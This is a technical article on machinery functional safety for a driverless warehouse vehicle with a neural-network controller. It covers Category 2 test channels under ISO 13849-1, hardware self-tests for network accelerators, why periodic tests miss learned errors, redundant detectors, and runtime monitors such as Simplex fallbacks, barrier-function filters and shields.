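A designer doesn't have to meet the ratio if the equipment runs the test when the demand comes, and detects the fault and stops the machine before anyone gets hurt. On the vehicle, the scanner detects a person, the logic signals the relay to open, and the test channel monitors the wheel speed. If the speed doesn't fall, the test channel opens the contactor.

The vehicle keeps moving while this happens. If the test channel needs 0.4 seconds to detect the problem and act, a vehicle at 3 m/s travels another 1.2 m. The trigger distance therefore has to grow from 3.6 m to 4.8 m, even though the extra distance is needed only when the relay fails. Hauke and colleagues refer to a hydraulic circuit with the same drawback. When the main shut-off valve fails, the equipment stops the movement by switching off another valve or the pump, and the machine takes longer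 to stop.

The vehicle's relay probably has to be tested this way, because testing it every 36 seconds would keep stopping the vehicle. DGUV notes that relays and contactors typically reveal a failure to open only when a demand requires them to open. The scanner's electronics and the logic don't have this problem.

Some safety functions must act continuously, such as holding a vehicle below a speed limit. Hauke and colleagues point out that no test rate is high enough for such a function, because there is no gap between demands in which to run the test. Category 2 is then possible only if the equipment always detects a fault and reacts to it before the hazard develops.

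### Faults that a passing test can miss

The 2023 edition requires at least 60% coverage in every part of the channel, so a high average can no longer make up for an untested part. Suppose the tests find 99% of dangerous failures in the scanner, 99% in the logic and none in the relay, and all three fail equally often. The average is 66%, which would meet the minimum for Category 2. DGUV already took the view in 2017 that Category 2 does not apply if a component of the channel can't be tested.

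Even a good test covers only what it exercises. Many rotary encoders, the sensors that measure how fast a wheel turns, produce two signals, the sine and the cosine of the wheel's angle. Whatever the angle α,

sin²α + cos²α = 1

so a controller can check the electronics at any moment by squaring and adding. Hauke and colleagues use a diagnostic coverage of 99% for this check. But if the coupling between the encoder and the drive shaft breaks, the encoder stops at some angle, the two squares still add up to one, and the vehicle appears to be standing still. A second encoder with its own coupling would reveal the break. For a comparison of two encoders, they conservatively estimate 95%.

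Brake checks have a similar gap. Reading back the relay contact shows that the relay opened, but does not detect worn brake linings. DGUV gives the example of a paper-cutting machine whose stopping time lengthens as parts wear, so the machine must detect an excessive overrun and shut down. The warehouse vehicle could measure its stopping distance whenever it brakes during normal operation, but it would have to allow for the load.

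These examples support DGUV's advice to place the check as close as possible to the execution of the safety function. Measuring a stop tests the brake, relay and wiring together, instead of only one of them as a contact reading does.

### Testing the hardware that runs a network

The computer that runs a neural network can break like any other. If the network is part of the safety function, as in the car whose monitor needs a trained classifier, hardware tests count toward the grade. On the warehouse vehicle, the scanner protects people if the network is badly trained or the computer running it breaks. Hardware tests are still useful there, because a faulty computer may drive badly and raise the demand rate.

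For complex or programmable logic with a coverage above 60%, ISO 13849-1 requires at least one check each for memory whose contents change, memory whose contents stay fixed, and the processing unit, where these are present. Each must have a coverage of at least 60%, according to DGUV. All three have counterparts in a network computer. The intermediate results change with every camera image, the weights (the numbers that training produced) stay fixed while the vehicle is in service, and multipliers and adders do the processing.

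A single wrong bit in a weight can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which bit it is. For a weight of 0.5 in the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is likely to swamp everything else in the calculation.

Checksums find both errors. The developer computes a short number from all the weights before delivery, and the vehicle repeats the computation and compares the results. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a common type of checksum, detects every single flipped bit and misses random corruption only about once in 4.3 billion cases. Reading 100 megabytes of weights at 10 megabytes a second takes 10 seconds, so the check fits into a 36-second interval. But it has to read the copy of the weights that the network uses. If the program checks the file in main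 memory while the accelerator, the chip that does the network's arithmetic, uses a damaged copy, the test passes even though the output is wrong.

Intermediate results have no fixed checksum because nobody knows them in advance. The computer can instead write test patterns into unused memory and read them back, or store a few extra bits with each value to detect errors when it reads the value.

For the processing unit, a self-test runs calculations with known results. At startup it can work through the whole chip, and during operation it can run in short slices between images. Another method checks the network's real calculations. Much of a network's work consists of multiplying a table of weights W by a list of inputs x. The sum of the outputs must equal the result of adding up each column of W first and then multiplying by x. For example, with

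W = [2 1; 0 3] and x = (4, 5)

the outputs are 13 and 15, which add up to 28. The column sums of W are 2 and 4, and 2 × 4 + 4 × 5 is also 28. If a damaged multiplier turns the 15 into 14, the sums differ and the computer knows that something is wrong. The column sums must come from the original weights, because sums taken from corrupted weights would agree with the corrupted output. Rounding also makes the two sums differ slightly on intact hardware, so the check needs a tolerance, and errors below the tolerance slip through.

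This check runs on every image, which matters for soft errors (brief disturbances that flip a bit without damaging the chip). An error in a stored weight stays there until the next checksum, but an error in an intermediate result is gone by the next image. A self-test that takes a thirtieth of a second and runs every 36 seconds is active about 0.1% of the time, so it will almost never coincide with an error in an intermediate result. DGUV considers software errors and soft errors in complex chips practically impossible to control completely, and gives this as one reason such chips can't count as well-tried components.

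### Stored inputs with known answers

Engineers can also test memory, arithmetic and software together by running the network on a stored input whose correct output they recorded on intact hardware. They should compare the output scores, not just the final label. A faulty chip might lower the score for "person" from 0.91 to 0.80, which leaves the label correct for this image but might change it for another. The test also detects a fault only if the fault changes the output for the stored input. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, so a wrong negative value can disappear before it reaches the output.

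A larger set of test images exercises more of the chip but takes longer to run. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) proposes a test that uses a single stored input and looks for a shift in the distribution of the network's outputs. The test is designed for memristive crossbars, which are grids of electrical components that store weights as conductances. A crossbar multiplies inputs by weights by applying voltages to its rows and summing the resulting currents on its columns. The conductances vary between chips and over a chip's life, so faults in this hardware can be gradual.

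Ahmed and Tahoori report that their test needs up to 10,000 times fewer inputs than existing methods and improves fault coverage by up to 24%. It uses 0.0123 megabytes of extra memory, up to 19,980 times less than those methods. Needing fewer inputs could make periodic testing possible where it otherwise would not be. A network that processes 30 images a second takes five and a half minutes to process 10,000 test images, far too long for a 36-second interval, but it can process a single test image in a thirtieth of a second.

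The 24% is harder to use because it is a gain over other methods, not a detection rate. It could mean, for example, an improvement from 70% to 87% if the gain is relative, or from 75% to 99% if it is in percentage points. Under ISO 13849-1, the first result would count as low coverage and the second as high. Ordinary digital accelerators also fail in different ways from crossbars, so a designer who uses one would need to measure coverage separately by injecting faults into that chip and counting how many the test finds.

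A test that feeds a stored image into the computer bypasses the camera, so it cannot detect a dirty lens. A test that points the camera at a printed pattern in the charging dock would also check the lens, but only at startup. Neither test can detect that the network learned the wrong thing.

### Who checks the checker?

The test channel can also fail. Losing it doesn't by itself disable the safety function, as ISO notes in its technical report on Markov models, so the vehicle keeps driving and stopping normally. The fault is latent, meaning it has no effect until something else goes wrong.

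For Category 2, the standard requires the test channel's mean time to dangerous failure to exceed half that of the channel it tests. If the working channel has 30 years, the test channel needs more than 15. That is a modest demand, and its effect can be calculated. Let λ_F be the dangerous failure rate of the working channel and λ_M that of the test channel. If nobody checks the test channel, the probability that the working channel fails within a service life T after the test channel has already failed is

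p = (1 − e^(−λ_F·T)) − λ_F/(λ_F + λ_M) · (1 − e^(−(λ_F + λ_M)·T))

If the mean time to failure is 30 years for the working channel and 15 years for the test channel, then in 20% of vehicles the test channel fails first and the working channel fails later within a 20-year service life. The working channel fails within those 20 years in 49% of vehicles, so the test channel has already failed in about two out of five of those cases. Tests with a nominal coverage of 90% would then detect only 53% of the dangerous failures. If both channels had a mean time to failure of 30 years, about a quarter of the working channel's failures would go undetected because the test channel had already failed. If the test channel's mean time were 300 years, the share would be about 3%.

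DGUV's general principle is that test equipment should not fail before the components it monitors, but equipment that only meets the permitted minimum often will. The handbook defends this modest requirement by arguing that it is inefficient to spend much more on the reliability of the test equipment than on the safety equipment itself. ISO's formulas include the test channel's failures but ignore any checks on it, which errs on the safe side.

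According to DGUV, developers may also grade test channel software one level lower than the safety function would otherwise require, so the test software for a PL d function can follow the rules for PL c. This seems reasonable for a program that opens a relay and reads back a contact, but less so for one that must check thousands of output scores from a neural network, because a mistake in the recorded answers or the tolerance would affect every vehicle in the fleet.

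The test channel must also be independent enough to keep working when the fault it tests for occurs. DGUV allows the program that performs a test to run inside the working channel, but the part that evaluates the result must normally be outside it, for example in a separate watchdog, a timer that stops the machine unless it receives a signal in time. A purely software test that switches off the output by itself is not acceptable, because a processor can't report a fault after it has crashed. A watchdog that receives only a regular pulse is not enough either, because the information sent to it has to show whether the monitored parts still work.

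Designers can find latent faults by triggering the test channel. At startup, the vehicle can withhold the watchdog's signal and confirm that the brakes close. It can open the relay and the contactor one after the other, because opening both together would hide a welded contact in either one. It can feed the comparison program a wrong checksum and confirm that the program raises an alarm. DGUV relaxes the basic requirements on test equipment if the process regularly uses that equipment in a way that reveals its dangerous failures.

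In two-channel equipment, a test only has to happen before the second channel fails, rather than before the next demand, so tests can be much less frequent. For relays and contactors, DGUV cites a minimum of one test a month at PL e and one a year at PL d. Processor and memory tests can run without interrupting work, once a shift in Category 3 and once an hour in Category 4. The test equipment in a two-channel system has no reliability target of its own, because the safety function would be lost only if three dangerous failures coincided.

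Wiring can prevent all of these checks from detecting faults. DGUV warns that faults can be masked when several position switches are wired in series to one input. Suppose one switch sticks and the logic detects that its two contacts disagree. If someone then operates a healthy switch in the same chain, the logic may register a correct change on both contacts and clear the alarm. Designers have to claim a lower diagnostic coverage for such circuits.

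People can find faults that automatic tests miss, for example by holding a test object in front of the scanner before each shift. DGUV accepts manual tests only in exceptional cases, because experience shows that workers often skip them because of idleness, time pressure or poor information. According to ISO, proof tests, which are full inspections at fixed intervals, are not usual in the machinery sector. A latent fault that the automatic tests cannot detect may therefore remain until the vehicle is scrapped or somebody needs the protection. The 2023 edition limits how much coverage a designer can claim for rare checks. If the designer relies on comparing signals that change only in use, DGUV says the signals may have to change at least once a month for a claim of 99% coverage, and less than one change a year may count as 0%.

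## Can periodic checks be extended to continuous oversight of a learned controller?

The periodic tests on the warehouse vehicle detect welded relays and damaged memory. Running them more often, or even continuously, would not detect a wrong decision by the neural network. ISO defines a test channel as one that tests the working channel's ability to perform the safety function "at certain times or continually", but even a continual test checks the equipment, not the command the network has just issued.

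### What periodic testing takes for granted

A periodic test catches a welded relay because the fault has five convenient properties. A trained network's errors generally lack them.

| Assumption | Welded relay | Error of a trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fault lasts until the next test | The contact stays welded | The wrong output may disappear with the next image |
| The fault begins at a random time in service | The relay worked at delivery | The weakness may have been in the weights since release |
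| The fault shows on the test input | Any command to open reveals it | Only certain images trigger it |
| Engineers know the correct result | The contact must open | Nobody has the correct output for a live image |
| Repair removes the fault | A new relay works | A new computer with the same weights repeats the error |

Suppose a worker in a dark coat stands in front of a dark rack, and the network misses the worker in 12 images in a row. At 30 images a second, the error lasts 0.4 seconds, until the worker steps into the light. A test every 36 seconds would rarely coincide with the error, and it would feed the network a stored image anyway. The weakness in the weights persists, but a test can reveal it only with an image that triggers it.

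More frequent tests help only against faults that arrive in service. A weakness left over from training was there before the vehicle entered service, and how often it causes trouble depends on what the vehicle encounters, not on its age. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error of a network N as

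G = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} · O(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The correct output is f(x), and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the network is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. G is therefore the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure that IEC 61508 also uses.

The same weights can therefore have different error rates in two warehouses. In an invented example, the network errs on 0.1% of ordinary images and 20% of images taken against the light. In a warehouse where 1% of images are taken against the light, it errs on 0.3% overall. In one with large windows, where the share is 10%, it errs on 2.1%. Delseny and colleagues show a similar effect when they convert errors per obstacle into errors per hour. A detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand fails 0.06 times an hour in a city with an obstacle every minute, but 0.001 times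 an hour in the countryside with one an hour.

A test can try both positions of a relay, but it cannot try every possible image. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a network built into hardware that decides whether an 80 × 60 pixel image shows a crossing. Its self-test includes 20 stored inputs with known results, while an image of that size with 256 shades of grey per pixel can take more than 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. The hardware also gave the same score and decision as its software model on all 639 test images, which is good evidence that the two compute the same thing. But the hardware would also pass this comparison if both misclassified an image in the same way.

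For live images, the vehicle has no recorded result to compare with the network's output. If it had a reliable source of correct outputs, it would not need the network. Bensalem and colleagues write that a monitor can act as an alarm that reports violations if engineers have a clear safety specification. If engineers have only samples, they say, the monitor has to predict whether the current input is safe, and its prediction may be wrong.

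Replacing the vehicle's computer and reloading the same weights repairs the hardware but leaves all of the network's errors in place. Retraining can remove some of those errors, but it may introduce others.

### Testing the same hundred images for ever

A network whose weights are fixed and whose output depends only on the current image always gives the same output for the same image, as long as the hardware is sound. If developers store 100 images that the network got right before release and use them as a periodic test in the vehicle, it will pass every time, however often it errs on other images.

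The 100 images did provide some information at release. If the developers picked them at random from the images the vehicle will encounter, a network with error rate p passes them all with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A network with a 1% error rate would therefore pass 37% of the time. Passing all 100 shows only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%.

Suppose the vehicle repeats the test every 36 seconds. In a year of continuous operation, it runs the test 876,000 times and collects 87.6 million correct answers. The justified upper limit on the error rate is still 3%, because every test uses the same 100 images. Treating the answers as independent trials would wrongly lower that limit to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. Even 3% is too low if the developers kept only the images the network got right.

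New images with verified labels would add information. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, the developers would need to test about 120 million independent images without a single error. Consecutive frames from one camera are far from independent, so the developers would have to record many more frames than that. Even a successful test would only estimate the average error rate and could not prevent the next wrong command.

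Stored images are more useful if the network changes after release. Rerunning them after retraining can reveal that the new version fails on an image the old version handled correctly. A controller that kept learning in service might also begin to fail on such images, and a periodic test could catch some of these failures. Morikawa and Matsubara believe, however, that the functional safety standards, as of 2020, do not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

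Repeated testing still works for the chip, too. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) proposes a test for an accelerator that loads a network's weights in blocks. Each time a new block arrives, the accelerator runs four test inputs through it in consecutive clock cycles, before the real data. The additional circuits take up 3% of the array's area. The test uses the network's own weights, so it exercises the multiplications that the chip is about to perform. A permanent hardware fault has all the properties in the table's middle column. The correct result follows from arithmetic, so the test doesn't depend on knowing what the camera image shows.

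### Checking every command before it takes effect

Engineers can apply only one part of the Category 2 scheme to decisions, the test at the moment of demand. A network that issues 30 commands a second leaves no useful gap between demands, and any command could be dangerous. The check therefore has to examine each command before the motors or brakes carry it out.

On the warehouse vehicle, such a check can use the stopping-distance formula in reverse. If the scanner measures a free distance d ahead, the vehicle can stop in time from any speed up to

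v_max = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2·a·d)

With a deceleration a of 1.5 m/s², a delay t of 0.2 seconds and 3 m of free space, the speed limit is 2.7 m/s, leaving out the safety margin. The monitor allows the network's command if it is 2 m/s, but at 3 m/s it rejects the command or brakes the vehicle. At 3 m/s, the vehicle also uses up 10 cm of free space for every thirtieth of a second that the check adds to the reaction time.

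This check evaluates the current command, so it doesn't depend on when an error began or how long it lasts. It also needs no representative test images, because it uses the actual situation. It does need a criterion, but a less demanding one than a correct answer. The monitor only has to determine which speeds leave room to stop in the aisle, not which speed is best.

Without a rule like this, engineers can fall back on examples. In the design that Bensalem and colleagues outline, developers record how the network represents each sample internally and whether its decision was right. They group similar records and enclose each group in a box. At runtime, the monitor accepts a decision if the new record falls in a box of good decisions and rejects it if the record falls in a box of bad ones. The aim is a guarantee of the form

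P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

meaning that, with a confidence of more than 1 − δ, the probability of an error is at most ε. The calculation needs the data in service to follow the same distribution as the samples. Deriving the combined guarantee for the whole monitor was still future work in 2023. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that a monitor which rejects every input would make any network safe and useless, so a claim about a monitor's safety means little without its rate of false alarms. How often actual monitors catch errors is a question for measurement.

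### Does Category 2 describe such a monitor?

Morikawa and Matsubara propose five safety concepts for learned components, one of which is a monitor. The monitor checks either the component's output or feedback from the actuator, and when it detects a dangerous situation, it stops the component or substitutes a safe value. Checking the output is faster because feedback from the actuator arrives only after the machine has begun to carry out the command.

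Once engineers have shown that the monitor and the component are independent, and that a failure of one cannot spread to the other, the monitor takes over the component's full SIL or its automotive counterpart. They can then develop the component under ordinary quality management, without a safety grade. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore claim safety only for the whole system, and do not claim that the component's development process or output is reliable.

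Their reference to Category 2, in the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, rests on a real similarity, but the obligations are almost reversed:

| | Test channel in Category 2 | Monitor around a learned component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part that performs the safety function | The channel under test | The monitor |
| What the check examines | Whether the channel can still act | Whether the present output is safe |
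| Effect if the checking part fails | The safety function remains, but later faults stay hidden | The safety function is lost |
| Reliability of the checking part | More than half the mean time to dangerous failure of the tested channel | Everything the required level demands |
| Software of the checking part | May follow the rules one level down | Must meet the full level |
| Grade of the part under observation | Full level | None |

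The test channel can be weaker because an accident happens only if the working channel fails as well. A monitor around an ungraded network has no such channel to rely on, so when the network makes a dangerous error, only the monitor can stop the vehicle.

Either reading can be consistent. If the engineers treat the network as the working channel of a Category 2 system at PL d, they have to show that it meets the requirements for PL d, which is what they wanted to avoid. They can instead assign the safety function to the monitor and leave the network ungraded, but the monitor then needs its own category and self-tests for its hardware. The danger is in combining the lighter requirements of each reading, which leaves an ungraded network and a monitor that meets only the rules for test equipment.

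For example, Category 2 allows a test channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of just over 15 years beside a working channel with one of 30 years. If that test channel has to carry the safety function alone and nothing checks it, it fails dangerously about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. That rate corresponds to PL b, two levels below the PL d that the machine may require. If the network needs the monitor to intervene once an hour on average, the vehicle can be expected to face an unprotected demand within about an hour of the monitor's failure.

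Morikawa and Matsubara avoid this mistake by giving the monitor the full original grade. But their reference to Category 2 is easy to misread, and the 2023 edition fits their proposal less well than the earlier wording did. The earlier wording called for a check of the safety function, which a reader could stretch to cover a check of the controller's output. The newer wording requires the check to detect a fault in the working channel, and a scanner that finds a person in front of the vehicle has not detected one.

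Three of the other concepts do without additional hardware. One relies on a documented, independently assessed training process. Another measures the component's dangerous failure rate and requires the probability P of a safe output to satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failures per hour and D is the demand rate. For PL d and one demand an hour, the component may fail at most once in a million demands. For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara give a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one failure in 40 million. Their example is a network that measures distance with normally distributed errors. Under that assumption, the safe range has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations to each side of the true value. Missing a person altogether is a different kind of error, and a bell curve fitted to small measurement errors says little about how often it happens.

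The last of the three concepts relies on a long record of use, for example a year or more, with exactly the same software and chip, so it rules out retraining. Morikawa and Matsubara score all five concepts for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and the work after retraining, with lower totals being better. The measured failure rate and the record of use each score 5, and the monitor and the assessed training process each score 7. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the monitor as the most applicable in practice, even though the extra hardware raises its score. After retraining, it needs only a new integration test. The scores are rough, and totals of cost and difficulty don't measure how much safety each concept provides.

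### Three or more learned components

Redundant learned components get the worst score, 11. The idea comes from the automotive standard ISO 26262, which treats a combination of three or more independent faults as a safe fault because it is so unlikely. Morikawa and Matsubara think wrong outputs from three or more networks might also count as a safe fault, if the networks err independently.

Combining networks is appealing because it can make missed detections much rarer. If each of three networks misses a person once in a thousand encounters, and their errors are independent, all three miss the same person once in a billion encounters. That is the failure rate if the vehicle stops whenever any network detects a person. Under a majority vote, the system fails when at least two networks miss the person, which happens about three times in a million encounters.

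The designers can bring the networks closer to independence by giving them different kinds of input and different tasks, or by using different models, training data and development teams. Each network must run on sufficiently independent equipment, detect its own faults and shut itself down without disturbing the others. Even then, each network may need measures against systematic failures at the full original grade. This removes much of the benefit, since the designers wanted to avoid grading a network. Morikawa and Matsubara also leave open whether wrong predictions can become as rare as hardware failures.

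Delseny and colleagues further divide dissimilarity into kinds that protect against different problems. Different training sets protect against corrupted data, different models against the weaknesses of one model type, and different software frameworks against faults in a framework. Separate sensors help with inputs that a network handles badly, while separate hardware protects only against hardware failures. Three copies of one network on three computers would therefore keep working if one chip broke, but they would all make the same prediction errors.

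In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how much the errors of different networks overlap. They drove a simulated car through a town and recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras. They ran seven object detectors on the centre camera's images and evaluated all 21 pairs and 35 triples. Their coverage measure is the average share of objects on which at least one detector was right. Missed objects and false detections both count as errors.

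A single detector, YOLOv8n, reached 80.6% coverage. Running it on five cameras raised coverage to 90.3%, and running five different detectors on one camera raised it to 95.6%. All five detectors err on the remaining 4.4%, so no voting rule can correct those errors. Comparing the outputs would not raise an alarm either, because the detectors agree on the wrong answer.

Their figures also allow a check on independence. For two detectors, the error rates add up to the share of objects that both get wrong plus the share that at least one gets wrong. With the sum fixed, the product of the two rates is greatest when they are equal, so half the sum, squared, is the most overlap that independent errors would produce on average:

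| Pair of detectors | Errors in common, measured | Errors in common if independent, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The two YOLO detectors, which belong to the same family, share almost four times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest coverage, still share nearly twice as many. Some objects are probably hard for every detector, for instance because they are small or partly hidden, which makes them a common cause of errors. These results come from one simulated town and general-purpose detectors, so the percentages will not carry over to a warehouse. But the results show that using different architectures is not enough to justify multiplying error rates.

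A voting rule that accepts a detection from any network catches the most people but also passes on every false alarm. A majority vote suppresses false alarms but can overrule the only network that detected the person. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) therefore explores vote weights that depend on a safety metric. These weights can favour networks that make less dangerous errors, but they can't recover an object that every network missed.

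Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, instead use two channels to detect obstacles for driverless freight trains. They conclude from the available performance data that a single channel based on neural networks cannot reach the hazard rate required for SIL 3, so they add a channel that uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. They still require a statistical test of whether the two channels fail independently, since fog or darkness could affect both.

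Delseny and colleagues note the difficulty that developers usually choose machine learning because no conventional method performs as well. But a conventional channel used only for protection doesn't have to match the network's performance. The scanner on the warehouse vehicle can't plan a route or recognise a pallet, but it can still stop the vehicle in front of an obstacle.

### Dividing the checks on the vehicle

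Engineers can keep the whole periodic scheme for the scanner, its logic, the brakes and the hardware that runs the network. They can also rerun stored images after each retraining. For the network's decisions, they need the scanner to check every command at the full performance level, because no interval between tests is short enough. Periodic testing, however frequent, does not provide the criterion for that check, which on this vehicle comes from the stopping distance. A car whose monitor needs a trained classifier has no such simple rule.

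## How does a monitor hand control to a verified fallback?

When the monitor rejects a command from the network, the vehicle needs another command in its place. The warehouse vehicle's substitute is to brake until it stands still. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed a general version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. A decision module, also verified, chooses between the two.

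### When the fallback has to take over

A Simplex system repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles.
2. The unverified controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module predicts the state to which this command would lead by the next cycle.
4. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that predicted state, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once.

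The takeover works because the fallback starts from the present state, and the monitor checked one cycle earlier that the fallback could keep the machine safe from there. If the monitor checked only that the next state was free of collisions, it could hand over too late. A vehicle half a metre from a person and approaching at 2 m/s won't hit them in the next twentieth of a second, but brakes that slow it at 2 m/s² can no longer stop it in time.

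Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the exact condition. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s under command a, β(s) the fallback's command in state s, and U the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states for which

s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R  and  R ∩ U = ∅

Once the machine is in R, the fallback can keep it there for ever, and R contains no unsafe state. The decision module has to switch whenever the proposed command a would take the machine out of this set:

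f(s, a) ∉ R

If the machine responds predictably, the decision module can simulate one step and check whether the result is in R. If the response is uncertain, it has to compute all the states the machine might reach and switch to the fallback if any of them lies outside R. Another method needs less computation. It shrinks R by the furthest the state can move in one cycle and switches as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. This method ignores the command, so it would interrupt the network even if the network was already braking.

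### The last moment to brake

Suppose the warehouse vehicle travels at 2 m/s and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². The scanner takes 0.08 s to deliver a measurement, the logic takes 0.02 s to evaluate it, and the brakes take 0.1 s to engage. The vehicle covers 0.4 m during this 0.2 s delay and another 1 m while braking. The monitor must therefore act before the gap falls to 1.4 m.

That figure holds only for a stationary obstacle, exact measurements and a monitor that checks continuously. The other rows of this table each change the first one in the way described:

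| Situation | Gap the vehicle needs |
| --- | --- |
| Stationary obstacle, exact measurements | 1.40 m |
| The next check comes 0.05 s later | 1.50 m |
| The next check comes 0.05 s later, and the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² until then | 1.56 m |
| The vehicle travels at 2.2 m/s, although the monitor measures 2 m/s | 1.65 m |
| The brakes manage only 1 m/s² | 2.40 m |
| A person walks towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s | 3.32 m |

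A speed reading that is 0.2 m/s too low makes the vehicle overrun by 25 cm, mostly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the machine. They note that one can usually reconstruct missing parts of the state from earlier measurements and commands, but that this is error-prone. Engineers can allow for a known range of error by calculating with its worst value, but they can't allow for errors outside that range, whether from a faulty sensor or from tampering.

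The last row shows why such monitors are often criticized as too conservative. A laser scanner can't reliably tell a walking person from a pallet, so a monitor that allows for walking people also brakes 3.3 m before every pallet, even though the network might have steered around it. A fallback that can also steer would have a larger recoverable set and would intervene later, but it would be much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

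### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the unverified controller stayed off after an intervention until a person enabled it again. This is safe, but a warehouse vehicle would have to wait for an operator after every intervention.

If the monitor returns control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds, the vehicle alternates between braking and accelerating as it approaches the obstacle. After a moment of braking, the slower vehicle needs less room to stop, so the network's next command passes the check. The network then accelerates, and the check fails again. The monitor therefore needs a stricter condition for returning control. Phan and colleagues propose either simulating the network for some time ahead and waiting until the simulation predicts no switch, or requiring a minimum distance from the switching boundary.

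The designers tested the second option on a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to brake. The designers add 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for objects that jut into the space between two sensor beams, so at that speed the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. The network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps. The choice of return condition doesn't affect safety, because the decision module keeps checking every command.

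Neural Simplex also uses the interventions to retrain the network. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover does not carry out, and a training program simulates their consequences and penalises the unrecoverable ones. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points, which produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without a monitor from 1,000 starting points, before and after these updates. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles stood in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller with other layouts, and the network still needs a monitor because it made unrecoverable errors in 8 runs. The recoverable set depends on the fallback and not on the network, so in principle the safety argument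 still holds after retraining.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A safety filter leaves the network in charge and changes only those commands that would break a rule. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a function h of the machine's state that is positive or zero in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −c · h

where c is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The closer the machine comes to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the network proposed.

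For the warehouse vehicle, leaving out the delay, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), the gap that would remain after full braking. If u is the commanded acceleration, negative for braking, the condition becomes

u ≤ a · (c·h/v − 1)

With a = 2 m/s² and c = 1 per second, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s may hold its speed but not accelerate when the gap is 3 m. At 2 m it has to brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at 1 m it has to brake fully. A Simplex monitor would not intervene until the gap was close to 1 m, and would then brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. With c = 5 per second, the vehicle could hold its speed until the gap fell below 1.4 m, so the designer can choose how early the filter acts by setting c.

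A shield does a similar job for machines that engineers can describe with a finite number of states and commands. For the vehicle, they might divide the aisle into 10 cm cells and the speed into steps. They then compute W, the set of states from which some choice of commands avoids a collision for ever, whatever the surroundings do.

| Method | Condition on a command | If the command fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
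| Simplex | The next state lies in R | The fallback takes over |
| Barrier function | dh/dt ≥ −c·h | The filter applies the nearest command that satisfies the condition |
| Strict shield | Every possible next state lies in W | The shield substitutes a permitted command |

Some shields don't enforce a strict rule. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) minimises the long-run average of a weighted sum, λ·c₁ + (1 − λ)·c₂, where c₁ measures poor performance and c₂ penalises each change the shield makes to a command. The weighting makes sense for the paper's case study, a set of traffic-light controllers, because an unnecessary change only adds some waiting time. But this kind of shield lets a bad command pass if changing it would raise the weighted sum more than allowing it, so it can't replace a strict rule where people might be hit. It also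 re-estimates how its surroundings behave and recomputes itself at intervals, so it changes while in service.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list the drawbacks of barrier filters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Near the boundary, small fluctuations in the measured state can switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the machine shudder and wears out its actuators. The filter must also solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and for some machines nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time. There may also be no permitted command. Full braking always satisfies the condition in the aisle example, but with several obstacles and limited steering, there may be no single command that satisfies every constraint. Finding a valid function h for a complicated machine with limited actuators is also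 an open problem.

Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands, increasing the fallback's share as the machine gets closer to danger. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If the network steers left around a person and the fallback steers right, the averaged command sends the machine straight toward the person.

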